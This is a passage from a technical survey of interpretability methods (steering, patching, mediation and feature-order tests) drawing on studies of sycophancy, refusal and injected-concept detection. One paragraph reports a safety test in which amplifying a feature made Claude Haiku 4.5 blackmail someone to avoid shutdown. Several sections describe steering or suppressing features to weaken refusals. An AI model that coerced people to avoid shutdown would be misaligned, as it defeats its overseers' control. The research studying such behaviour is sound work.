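*Hidden Commitment* (2026) comes close to this design. A Qwen model answered questions from one of two documents, and the researchers steered it over the last tokens of the prompt and the start of the text in which it made its choice. Without steering, it used the second document in 51.5 per cent of 200 cases. Steering towards that document raised the share to 74.7 per cent of the cases with a clear choice, and steering away lowered it to 32.2 per cent. Steering in a matched random direction left it between 51.0 and 52.3 per cent. Because the steering extended into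 the choice itself, part of the effect may still come from directly changing the model's words. Repeating the test with steering on the prompt alone would show how large that part is.

When a model reasons before it answers, researchers can steer only the reasoning and not the answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tried this with emotion directions that shifted Qwen3-4B's choices between gambles. Restricting the steering to the reasoning did not reliably reduce the overall shift, so the shift probably did not come mainly from steering the answer's tokens directly. However, the steered reasoning may already have stated a choice that the model then only had to repeat. The steering of pre-reasoning decisions described earlier was not restricted to the reasoning.

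### How strongly to steer

A researcher can find a realistic steering strength by measuring the feature in ordinary runs. If a "digits do not match" feature averages 0 on true sums and 6 on false ones and never exceeds 10, raising its activation by 6 on a true sum imitates a false one. Raising it by 40 creates a state that the model never reaches by itself.

Such a state can activate what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive in ordinary runs but influence behaviour under an intervention. Suppose a unit promotes the word "wrong" only when the mismatch feature exceeds 15. Adding 40 would activate the unit and change the reply, even though the unit plays no part when the model normally checks sums. Steering with a random direction of the same length would not reveal the problem,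 because only the mismatch direction activates the unit.

Even moderate steering can produce an unusual activation if natural activations lie along a curve, because a straight line between two points on the curve leaves it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) therefore compares ordinary steering with a method that moves activations along the curved surface where natural ones lie.

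Researchers can also check the whole edited activation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did so for several kinds of edit to Gemma 3:

| Comparison | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Edited and original activations | Above 0.99 | 0.91–1.10 |
| Activations from different unedited trials (5th to 95th percentile) | 0.997–1.000 | 0.90–1.11 |

The lengths were in the natural range, although a cosine just above 0.99 would be slightly outside it. A second check is more convincing because general disruption would not easily explain its result. Edits at the next token moved activations about as far from their normal values but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence.

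### Activation plateaus

Steering can also be too weak to reveal a cause. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found regions where small changes to an activation barely affect the output, while equally small changes at a region's boundary can affect it greatly. The boundaries became sharper with training and model size, and untrained models had no such regions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured the size of these plateaus in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated activations at layer 2 towards a chosen direction without changing their length, and recorded how much the second-to-last layer changed. This change stayed small up to a certain angle and then grew. A researcher who tests only one weak push may therefore dismiss a real cause. It is safer to try several strengths, up to the largest that occurs naturally.

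Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested whether models respond differently to directions that represent concepts. They pushed activations along mixtures of two directions. Let $x$ and $y$ be the sizes of the push along each, in units of the push that would leave the plateau by itself. They fitted the boundary of the plateau with

$$x^p + y^p = 1$$

If $p = 2$, a mixture leaves the plateau at the same size as either direction alone. If $p > 2$, an even mixture has to be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large to leave it.

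| Directions | Average $p$ | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means between matched prompts | 2.42 | 6% |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 4% |
| Average difference between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 | 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 1% |

The difference is small, but it recurred in six models for the difference-in-means directions. It fits the theory that models suppress noise while preserving features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could instead reflect a more general robustness, or a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards natural ones. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) likewise describes natural activations as lying in basins that attract nearby ones. None of this shows whether a feature comes before or after the answer, since a model can be just as sensitive to a feature that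 carries the answer as to one that causes it.

Plateaus also make random directions an easy control to beat, because a random push may be too weak to move the activation off the plateau. A stricter control is to use average activation differences between randomly paired prompts, which vary in the same ways as real activations but represent no particular concept.

### Controls for a direction's specificity

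In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared steering with three kinds of control, applying contrastive activation addition to seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layers and strengths on one set of two-option questions and tested the resulting 109 interventions on another. On average, steering raised the probability of the intended option by 0.124 (95 per cent interval 0.105 to 0.144).

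For each intervention, Raj built 20 control directions of each kind:

- **Matched norm:** random directions with the same length as the real one.
- **Shuffled labels:** directions from the same examples, after swapping the two answers in a random half of the pairs.
- **Matched off-target disruption:** random directions, scaled until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did, measured by KL divergence.

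| Control | Average gain | Interventions that beat the 97.5th percentile of their controls |
|---|---|---|
| Matched norm | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Matched off-target disruption | 0.003 | 84% |

The averages make the controls look weaker than they are. A random direction is as likely to push towards the intended option as away from it, so the average would be near zero even if individual directions had large effects. The last column is more informative, although 20 directions give only a rough estimate of a 97.5th percentile.

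The shuffled directions may have done best because shuffling does not fully remove the original direction. If every pair had the same difference, a shuffled average would point exactly along the original direction or against it. Raj rescaled these averages to full length, so some of them may have been close to the original direction.

Together, the controls are good evidence that the effect depends on the direction, not just on the size of the intervention or on general disruption. They do not show that the direction is an upstream cause, because a feature that carries the answer would also pass all three controls, and Raj took the directions from the position of the answer and began steering where the answer begins. The scoring does rule out a simple preference for one letter, because the intended option could have either letter.

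Raj also steered written replies, which serve as a second behaviour. A language model that did not know which replies Raj had steered scored them from 0 to 4 for the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy rose and fell as intended. Hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered, so steering seems more likely to have disrupted the model than to have controlled a tendency to hallucinate. Raj had chosen these strengths to lower scores by at most 3 percentage points on any of three benchmarks, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics, which was not one of them, fell by an average of 10 points.

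### Patching between matched runs

Patching is less artificial than steering because the new value comes from an ordinary run. If a researcher copies the mismatch feature from "47 + 38 = 95" into the run on "47 + 38 = 85", the edit has a realistic size for that sum. A steering vector instead applies an average difference to every prompt.

The patched run can still be unnatural because it contains a mismatch signal alongside digits that match. Copying an entire activation avoids some of this conflict, but it also copies any features at that token that carry the answer, so a test of one feature should copy only that feature's value.

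Patching from two kinds of run can help separate the causes of an answer from features that carry the answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied models that adopt a user's wrong opinion. The researchers patched attention heads from runs with a misleading opinion and, separately, from runs with swapped answer labels. Both changes can alter the answer, but only the first involves an opinion.

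In the earlier layers, some heads had an effect only in the test with the misleading opinion, and a head's effect in one test barely predicted its effect in the other ($r = 0.26$). In later layers, heads had an effect in both tests, and the two effects were strongly correlated ($r = 0.85$). This is what one would expect if early heads carry the opinion and late heads retrieve the answer, whatever determined it. But a late head could also combine several kinds of evidence before the model settles on an answer, so an effect in both tests does not prove that a head acts after the decision.

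### Total, direct and indirect effects

A patched feature can influence the output by several routes. Let $e$ be the mismatch feature, $v(e)$ the verdict it produces, and $Y(e, v)$ the log-odds of the reply "wrong". If patching changes the feature from $e_0$ to $e_1$, its effects are:

$$\text{total} = Y(e_1, v(e_1)) - Y(e_0, v(e_0))$$

$$\text{direct} = Y(e_1, v(e_0)) - Y(e_0, v(e_0))$$

$$\text{indirect} = Y(e_0, v(e_1)) - Y(e_0, v(e_0))$$

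The total effect is measured with the verdict free to respond to the patch, the direct effect with the verdict held at its old value, and the indirect effect by changing only the verdict. The verdict is the mediator, the feature through which the indirect effect passes.

Suppose that $v = e/2$ and $Y = -3 + 2v + 0.25e$, and that patching raises $e$ from 0 to 4.

| Run on a true sum | $e$ | $v$ | Log-odds of "wrong" | Probability |
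|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 0 | −3 | 5% |
| Mismatch patched in, verdict free to change | 4 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Mismatch patched in, verdict held | 4 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Verdict patched in alone | 0 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

The total effect is 5, of which 1 is direct and 4 is indirect. The mismatch feature is an upstream cause because its indirect effect works by changing the verdict. The two parts add up to the total only because $Y$ is a simple sum. In percentage points, the direct and indirect effects are 7 and 68, which do not add up to the total of 83.

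This use of "indirect effect" is narrower than the earlier one, which covers any change in the output caused by setting a single feature to a new value. Measuring that broader effect does not show whether the feature affects the output through the decision or bypasses it.

### Generative Causal Mediation

Most patching studies score a single output token, but a refusal or a poem extends over many. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, score whole replies instead. For each of three tasks, they wrote 50 pairs of nearly identical prompts:

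| Task | Original prompt | Contrasting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | How to plant a flower | How to plant a bomb |
| Sycophancy | A haiku the user loves | The same haiku, which the user hates |
| Style | Answer in prose | Answer in verse |

The model's own replies to the two prompts, $r_o$ and $r_c$, serve as the contrasting responses. The researchers then ran the original prompt $p_o$, replaced one attention head's output $z_o$ with its output $z_c$ from the contrasting prompt, and measured how far the model now preferred the contrasting reply:

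$$\text{IE} = \log \pi(r_c \mid p_o, z_o \leftarrow z_c) - \log \pi(r_o \mid p_o, z_o \leftarrow z_c)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a reply. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ranked the heads by this score, by a gradient-based estimate of it, and by a version that sets each head to zero. For comparison, they also chose heads at random and by how well a probe on each head separated the two kinds of reply.

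They steered the chosen heads in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, using three steering methods, 12 proportions of heads and 10 strengths. A reply counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the intended behaviour, fluency and relevance. Averaging their results by task gives these success rates:

| Task | Patching | Gradient estimate | Setting heads to zero | Probes | Random heads |
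|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 34% | 32% | 18% | 23% | 18% |
| Sycophancy | 63% | 63% | 44% | 60% | 50% |
| Verse | 24% | 26% | 16% | 20% | 14% |
| All tasks | 40% | 40% | 26% | 34% | 27% |

Patching chose better heads than probes on average, but the advantage depended on the steering method. It was large when the researchers steered with a difference in means (51 per cent for patching against 37 for probes) and almost disappeared when they overwrote each head with its average value on the contrasting prompts (39 against 37). With the second method, steering the heads chosen by probes was much better at making the Qwen model write verse (45 per cent against 20 for patching).

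The comparison also puts the probes at a disadvantage. Each probe read its head at the last token of the finished reply, where there are many after-effects of the reply. Patching may have done better partly because the probes read the wrong position. Probes at the last token of the prompt would be a fairer comparison.

These rates come from the same prompts that the researchers used to choose the heads. On new datasets, the best settings succeeded in 40 to 80 per cent of cases for refusal, 20 to 80 per cent for verse and 10 to 30 per cent for sycophancy.

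The design does not separate deciding on a response from producing its style. The score covers every word of the reply, so a head can rank highly because it detects harm, because it carries the decision to refuse, or because it makes apologetic phrases more likely. The causal diagram for each task has only one variable between prompt and reply, with no separate variable for the decision. In one example, a steered model said in effect that promoting peace was a noble goal, then refused to write a speech about it because the speech might seem to glorify violence. That reply could come from a changed judgement of harm or from a stock refusal.

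The sycophancy task has a further ambiguity. The contrasting reply is critical because the user in that prompt hates the haiku, so steering may make the model respond as if this user hated it too. The model would then be just as sycophantic, but it would be agreeing with a different opinion.

Scoring several versions of each reply, such as a polite one and a curt one, would help separate the decision from tone. A head that contributes to the decision should raise the scores of both refusals relative to both acceptances, while a head for tone should raise the scores of the polite replies whether or not they refuse. Heads that carry the answer would still need a separate test.

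### When steering works and ablation does not

Setting heads to zero may have been a poor way to select them in this study because the researchers did it on the original prompts, such as the one about planting a flower. A head that signals harm should have little to signal there, so removing its output would change the reply little, even if patching in a harm signal would cause a refusal. The zeroing and patching results could therefore both be correct.

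Other mixed results have several possible explanations, which call for different tests:

| Result | Possible explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Steering changes the answer, ablation does not | The feature is inactive on the prompts tested | Ablate it where it is active |
| | Redundancy: another feature does the same work | Ablate both together |
| | The steering made a larger change than the ablation | Repeat both with changes of the same size |
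| | The steering activated a hidden pathway | Patch in a value from an ordinary run |
| Ablation changes the answer, steering does not | The feature works only in combination with others | Patch in the whole group |
| | The push was too weak to leave a plateau | Increase the strength within the natural range |
| | The ablation disrupted the model | Substitute a value from a matched run |

Ablation and steering can appear to conflict because they change a feature by different amounts, which is easy to overlook. Suppose mean ablation lowers the mismatch feature by 2 units on a false sum and leaves the verdict unchanged, while steering adds 12 units on a true sum and reverses it. These results would both follow if changing the verdict took a shift of 5 units. Swapping the feature's values between the true and false sums would test both directions with changes of the same size.

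## Establishing which of two features comes first

A feature that changes the answer under both steering and patching may still act after the model has computed that answer. A researcher can narrow this down by changing each of two candidate features and checking whether the other changes. If changing "digits do not match" changes "say wrong", but changing "say wrong" does not change "digits do not match", the mismatch feature comes first.

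### The order test step by step

Let A be the feature that may come earlier and B the feature that may come later.

1. Change A and measure B.
2. Change B and measure A.
3. Change A while holding B at its original value, and measure the answer.

The table gives invented numbers for the checked sum. The researcher runs the model on a true sum and raises each feature to the value it usually has on false sums.

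| Run on a true sum | "Digits do not match" (A) | "Say wrong" (B) | Preference for "wrong" over "right" (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 1 | −3.0 |
| A raised | 6 | 7 | 1.0 |
| B raised | 0 | 7 | −1.0 |
| A raised, B held | 6 | 1 | −2.5 |

Raising A also raises B, but raising B does not affect A, so A comes first. The last row shows how much of A's influence depends on B. Raising A moves the answer by 4.0 logits when B can change, but by only 0.5 when the researcher holds B at 1. The remaining 3.5 logits therefore pass through B. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) likewise subtracts the direct effect from the total effect to get the indirect effect.

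The holding step is necessary because ordinary patching cannot distinguish between two arrangements, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains. In mediation, A affects the output through B. In amplification, A affects the output directly, while B picks up A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. If "say wrong" only adjusted a signal that reached the output by another path, holding the "say wrong" feature fixed would leave most of the 4.0 logits in place.

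The three steps can give several combinations of results:

| Changing A changes B | Changing B changes A | Effect of A on the answer with B held | Likely relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Mostly gone | A acts through B |
| Yes | No | Mostly intact | B is a side effect of A |
| No | No | Intact | Separate paths, or a shared earlier cause |
| Yes | Yes | Varies | The directions overlap, or the features recur in several layers |

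For example, raising the mismatch feature would also raise the latent that marks the column containing the error. Holding that latent fixed would not weaken the mismatch feature's effect on the verdict, so the latent is a side effect.

If the text is fixed and B appears only in later layers than A, changing B and measuring A only checks that the code works. This test is informative when both features appear across the same range of layers.

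Overlapping directions can make two features seem to influence each other. Suppose a researcher measures feature B by projecting the activation onto a direction that has a cosine of 0.3 with feature A's direction. Adding 10 units of A then raises the measured value of B by 3 units before the model computes anything further. Measuring B immediately after the edit and again a few layers later helps separate this overlap from a real effect.

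Researchers also differ in how much they hold fixed. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) describes path patching as freezing every activation except the ones under study, which isolates the link between two components. The persona study swaps a component's contribution only in the final residual stream, just before the output step. This swap removes every path through later layers, whereas the order test removes only the path through B. A "direct effect" of 0.5 logits can therefore mean different things in different papers.

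Showing that feature A comes before feature B places A upstream of the decision only if B is a good marker of the decision itself. For example, "say wrong" might pass the same test against a still later feature that promotes the exact token "wrong", even if "say wrong" comes after the decision.

### What can spoil the test

The most common problem is a parallel path. If a second latent also carries the verdict, A can still affect the output through that latent while the researcher holds B fixed, and B will look less important than it is. SAEs make this likely because they can spread one signal over several latents and miss part of it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that their SAEs left 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. They treated this error as a separate component so that the analysis would include its influence.

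Interactions are harder to see. In the worked example, 3.5 logits pass through B when A changes, yet raising B alone moves the answer by only 2.0. The other 1.5 logits arise only when both features change together:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a_1,b_1) - Y(a_1,b_0) - Y(a_0,b_1) + Y(a_0,b_0)$$

Here $Y$ is the preference for "wrong", and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the original and changed values of each feature. The table gives $1.0 + 2.5 + 1.0 - 3.0 = 1.5$. Crediting all 3.5 logits to B would be misleading, since nearly half of them also require A.

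Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, argue that transformers are prone to such interactions because the residual stream always carries some information around whichever component a researcher patches. For a smooth output function, they show that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_R$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the patched component's output, $\delta_R$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the output. The interaction vanishes if the output responds in a straight line. It also tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar.

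Their experiments compared two ways of patching attention heads. One puts a head's output from a contrasting prompt into the normal run, and the other puts its normal output into the contrasting run. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the Mary-and-John sentences described earlier, contrasted with sentences that repeated no name, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

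Restoring a head can have a much larger effect than disrupting it. For example, restoring one head that copies the right name to the output raised the preference for that name by 2.58 logits in the contrasting run, but disrupting the same head in the normal run lowered the preference by only 0.29.

Some early steps in the computation had the opposite problem. Nine heads help detect the repeated name and pass on its position. All nine ranked among the top 26 of 144 heads when the researchers disrupted them in the normal run, but only one did when they restored the heads in the contrasting run. Restoring these heads alone does little because the rest of the model still receives a sentence with no repeated name. A researcher who tests an upstream feature only by adding it to the contrasting prompt could easily miss it.

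Vaidvanathan and colleagues also disrupted these heads in pairs with the heads that use their information. In all 36 pairs, disrupting one head had less effect when the other was already disrupted, as expected if both are steps on a path that needs them both. But the interaction has the same value whichever head the researcher disrupts first, so it cannot show which head comes earlier.

Normalisation creates a different kind of false link between features A and B. Before a layer uses the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. Suppose the vector has length 100 and a researcher adds 50 units of A in a direction perpendicular to it. The length rises to about 112, so after rescaling every other feature is about 11 per cent weaker. B may then fall even if A has no specific connection to it. The researcher can get a baseline for this effect by adding 50 units in a direction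 unrelated to either feature.

Holding B fixed can also put the model into a state that never occurs naturally. A run with a strong mismatch signal and an inactive "say wrong" feature may activate the hidden pathways described in the previous section. The remaining 0.5 logits might come from this conflict rather than from a direct path the model normally uses. Testing several intermediate values of A would show whether the remaining effect grows smoothly with A or appears suddenly at an unusual combination of A and B.

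If changing A makes the model write a different first word, B may change at the next token because of that word rather than A's activation. To avoid this, the researcher can score only the first token or supply the same text in every run.

### Estimating many links at once

A shortlist of 100 latents contains 4,950 pairs, which is too many to test thoroughly. Marks and colleagues estimate the links with gradients instead. For an earlier feature $u$ and a later feature $d$, their estimate of the effect on the output measure $m$ through a direct link from $u$ to $d$ is

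$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\left(\frac{\partial d}{\partial u} - \sum_k \frac{\partial d}{\partial k}\frac{\partial k}{\partial u}\right)(u' - u)$$

where $u'$ is the feature's value on the contrasting prompt and each $k$ is a feature between the two. The sum removes the part of the influence that travels through intermediate features. Suppose that raising $u$ by 1 raises $d$ by 0.8, but also raises an intermediate feature by 1.2, and that each unit of the intermediate feature raises $d$ by 0.5. The intermediate path accounts for 0.6, which leaves 0.2 for the direct link.

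They applied this method to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like". The map begins with features for whether the subject is singular or plural. Other features mark the end of the inserted clause and help move that information there, and late features promote the matching verb form. This is a plausible order from evidence to answer. But the map, which contains 86 features and error terms, accounts for only about a fifth of the model's performance, so it leaves out much of the computation.

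These estimates have the same saturation problem as attribution. Marks and colleagues found that a single gradient underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the model, and they used integrated gradients to correct for this. A researcher can use such a map to choose pairs for the order test, then measure the most important links directly.

### Tracing refusal backwards

One way to choose B is to start with a direction that already seems to mark the decision and look for earlier features that influence it. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports a short exploratory study that did this in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers used the refusal direction at layer 15, which earlier work had shown to control whether the model refuses. They let $R$ be the activation along this direction at the last token of the prompt, and scored each SAE latent at layer 5 by

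$$g_i = \sum_t \frac{\partial R}{\partial h_t}\cdot d_i$$

where $h_t$ is the layer-5 activation at prompt token $t$ and $d_i$ is the latent's direction. A high score means that slightly raising the latent throughout the prompt should increase the later refusal signal.

The researchers wrote three harmless requests that could be mistaken for harmful ones, and the model answered all three. They then added individual high-scoring latents to the prompt's tokens, but not to the reply's, usually at the strongest activation recorded for that latent.

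| Request | Labels of latents they added |
|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination |
| Testing the effect of a new bacteria in a laboratory | Death, infectious disease, apocalypse |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Scam, hiding, fake |

The model generally refused or gave a warning instead of helping, and the reasons it gave matched the latent. With the "scam" latent, for instance, it declined to explain how to scam people. On the hugging request, the top latents also raised the refusal signal more than randomly chosen latents did. Latents with strongly negative scores on that request represented friendly readings of it, such as greetings and farewells.

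Layer 5 comes before layer 15, and changing the latents at layer 5 changed the signal along the refusal direction at layer 15, so the study establishes that these latents can influence that signal. The study did not hold the signal at its original value while adding the latents, so we don't know how much of their effect on the reply passes through the refusal direction.

The score also uses only the gradient, so it identifies latents that could cause a refusal rather than latents that did. The model had complied with all three requests, so there was no refusal to explain. The researchers wanted to try prompts that the model already refuses, but they expected the refusal signal to be saturated on those prompts, which would weaken the gradient. Integrated gradients may help with saturation.

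A commenter on the study objected that models often appear to refuse first and make up a justification afterwards, so a stated reason that mentions scams does not show that a scam feature caused the refusal. The researchers agreed that this happens, but replied that the reasons in these examples matched the latents they had added.

That match could also arise if the "scam" latent supplies the word "scam" after the decision. The researchers steered only the prompt, but attention can still draw on the altered prompt while the model writes its reply. Steering with the refusal direction also produced specific reasons, including a warning about fraud in response to the payment request, so the model can evidently find a suitable reason without being steered with a specific harm latent. The change in the layer-15 signal is better evidence of order because it comes before any word of the reply.

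The researchers described their prompts as "very cherry-picked". They expect the method to work on borderline requests, where a small change in meaning can reverse the decision, but to yield less interpretable latents on other requests. They also chose layer 5 arbitrarily. The study is a useful demonstration of the method, but it doesn't show how the model usually decides to refuse.

### Holding the refusal features

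In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) asked whether such effects come directly from harm features or from the refusal features that harm features influence. They studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on seven categories of harmful request. Among the latents most relevant to refusal, they separated those that appeared in every category from those that appeared in only some.

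Yeo and colleagues changed either the shared latents or the specific ones while holding the other group at its original values. Changing the shared latents reduced refusals much more than changing the specific ones. In Llama, changing the specific latents had little effect. They suggest that the specific latents represent concepts such as violence or drugs, which affect refusal through the shared latents.

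A small effect with the shared latents held fits this explanation, but the specific latents might simply be unimportant. To distinguish the two, a researcher needs to know what happens when the later features are free to respond. Yeo and colleagues measured this for a set of harm latents, comparing it with a random set:

| Measure | Latents turned down | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression of refusal latents | Harm set | 0.48 | 0.51 |
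| Suppression of refusal latents | Random set | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Fall in probability of a refusal's first word | Harm set | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Fall in probability of a refusal's first word | Random set | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Turning down the harm latents therefore weakened the refusal latents and made refusal less likely. The random set also had an effect in Llama, so some of the suppression there came from disturbing the model in general. The results support the view that recognising harm comes before refusing, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the two are separated at different token positions.

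### Following a feature's connections forwards

A researcher can also start with a candidate feature and trace which later features it affects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tried this at Anthropic with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers, which makes connections between features easier to calculate.

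When a model was asked for the colour of grass, two features responded to "green" in similar layers and on the same token of the prompt, and both promoted words for green. Inhibiting Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting Feature A had no effect.

Features A and B differed in their connections to later features. Goel and colleagues ranked these connections by strength, weighted by how often the two connected features are active together. Feature A mostly fed features for hexadecimal colour codes, the strings of digits and letters that represent colours in computer code, while Feature B fed features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". This suggested that Feature A should matter when the answer was a colour code. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, inhibiting Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code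 for blue.

The follow-up is convincing because it tests a prediction derived from the connections. It also shows that a feature with no effect on the answer to one question can help cause the answer to another.

To see whether connections help more generally, Goel and colleagues collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, inhibiting only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. They scored the position of the correct feature as

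$$\text{normalised rank} = \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

so that 0 is perfect and random guessing gives an average of 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| Text and the output words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Text and later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Adding the connections to the usual descriptions improved the score from 0.446 to 0.355 (lower is better). In a group of five, this would move the correct feature from an average position of about 2.8 to about 2.4, where 3 is chance. The improvement is modest, and ten groups are too few to measure it precisely. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

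They also give an example from a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but most fed features for discussing it. One fed features for acting on it, and only amplifying that candidate made the model resort to blackmail. Haiku normally recognised the scenario as a test and refused, so the result shows that the feature can cause blackmail, but not that it does so in ordinary runs.

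Such connections can help a researcher identify likely traces. In the checked sum, "correcting someone" would feed features for polite phrasing, while "digits do not match" would feed the verdict. But "say wrong" would also have strong connections to the output, so the method cannot separate an upstream cause from a feature that carries the answer. The ranking also reflects how features behave together across many texts, which may differ from how they behave on the prompt under study.

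### Evidence and gates in the detection of injected concepts

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more complete example of ordering features. It uses the same kind of task as the informal ablation of 11 latents described earlier, but with a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. The researchers added the directions of 500 concepts, such as bread or justice, at layer 37 of 62 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Unlike the smaller model, Gemma 3 27B never reported an injected thought in trials without an injection.

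The model detected some concepts far more often than others. Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into 242 that it detected in at least 32 per cent of trials and 258 that it detected less often, and took the difference between the two groups' average directions. Unusually, this contrast cannot contain after-effects of the model's answer, because the researchers obtained the concept directions from separate prompts before asking the model to detect anything.

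To test whether this difference explained detection, they split each concept's direction into two parts, the component along the difference and the remainder. They then replaced one part with the corresponding part of a concept from the other group.

| Concepts | Original detection rate | Component along the difference swapped | Everything else swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
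| Seldom detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both parts mattered by similar amounts, so a study that kept only the difference in means would have missed much of the cause. A second test also counts against the idea that detection depends on a single direction. The researchers took pairs of often-detected concepts and injected the difference between them, both as it was and reversed. The model detected both injections in 23.3 per cent of pairs, but a mechanism that only measured activation along one direction would respond to only one of them.

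Macar and colleagues then looked for features between the injection and the answer. They used transcoders on the MLPs because no single attention head appeared to matter, whereas averaging out the MLP at layer 45 lowered detection from 39.0 to 24.2 per cent. They identified two kinds of feature:

- **Gates** promote the answer "No". They are active by default, and an injection suppresses them. Macar and colleagues took the 200 features that most directly favoured "No" over "Yes", which lie mainly in layers 45 to 61.
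- **Evidence carriers** become more active as the injection grows stronger, and their connections tend to suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of them, concentrated just after the injection at layer 38. Some respond to particular concepts, such as geological terms for granite, and others to general features of language such as interjections.

Their main experiment on the gates works as a holding test. They injected a concept but held the gates at the values they would have had without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. In the reverse test, they copied the gates' suppressed values into runs without an injection, and detection rose from zero to at most 25.1 per cent.

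| Change | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| No injection | 0% |
| Injection, gates held | 10.1% |
| No injection, gates changed alone | Up to 25.1% |
| Injection, gates free to respond | 39.5% |

The injection therefore raises detection by 39.5 points, of which 29.4 depend on the gates' response. Changing the gates alone recovers 25.1 of these, so the interaction is about 4 points. Most of the effect seems to pass through the gates, at least for these injections.

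To test whether the carriers come before the gates, the researchers reset the carriers to the values they have without an injection and measured one prominent gate at layer 45. For six example concepts, the gate's activation roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting control features with weak connections to the gate had almost no effect. These carriers are in earlier layers, so the gate could not have caused their activity within the same pass. Resetting 441,000 carriers also lowered detection from 38.6 to 13.8 per cent.

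These results support the view that the injection affects the carriers first, then the gates, and then the answer. A further test would reset the carriers while holding the gates at their suppressed values. If the carriers work mainly through the gates, detection should stay close to 38.6 per cent. A large fall would mean that the carriers also affect the answer by other paths, or that resetting so many features disrupts the model.

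A small ablation can easily miss a cause, as it could with the carriers. Copying all of them into runs without an injection raised detection to only about 10.5 per cent, and resetting the top-ranked ones had modest effects. Each carrier contributes little, and different concepts activate different carriers, so ablating 11 latents would probably have had no detectable effect even if all 11 had been carriers.

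The gates pose a different problem for contrastive analysis because they become less active when the model detects an injection. A search for features that are more active in detected trials would miss them, and might instead return features that favour "Yes". Macar and colleagues tested the 200 features that most directly favoured "Yes". Resetting them or copying them into other runs made no meaningful difference to detection. Several responded to emphatic expressions in informal text. The injection activated the 200 features, but they did not appear to drive the answer.

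It is less clear whether the gates help decide the answer or carry a default "No" to the output. The researchers selected the gates for their direct effect on the words "Yes" and "No", and the most prominent gate is active on phrases such as "say no". When the researchers made the model begin its reply by claiming a detection, resetting the gates only reduced how often it could name the concept from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. The model therefore kept much of the information about the injection but had mostly lost the tendency to report it. Repeating the gate test with "A" and "B" as the possible answers would help show whether the gates represent a judgement or a word.

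Macar and colleagues checked the order with a second method, which they call steering attribution. For injection strength $s$, output measure $L$ and feature activations $a_i$ at one layer, the effect of a small increase in strength is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s} + \text{error term}$$

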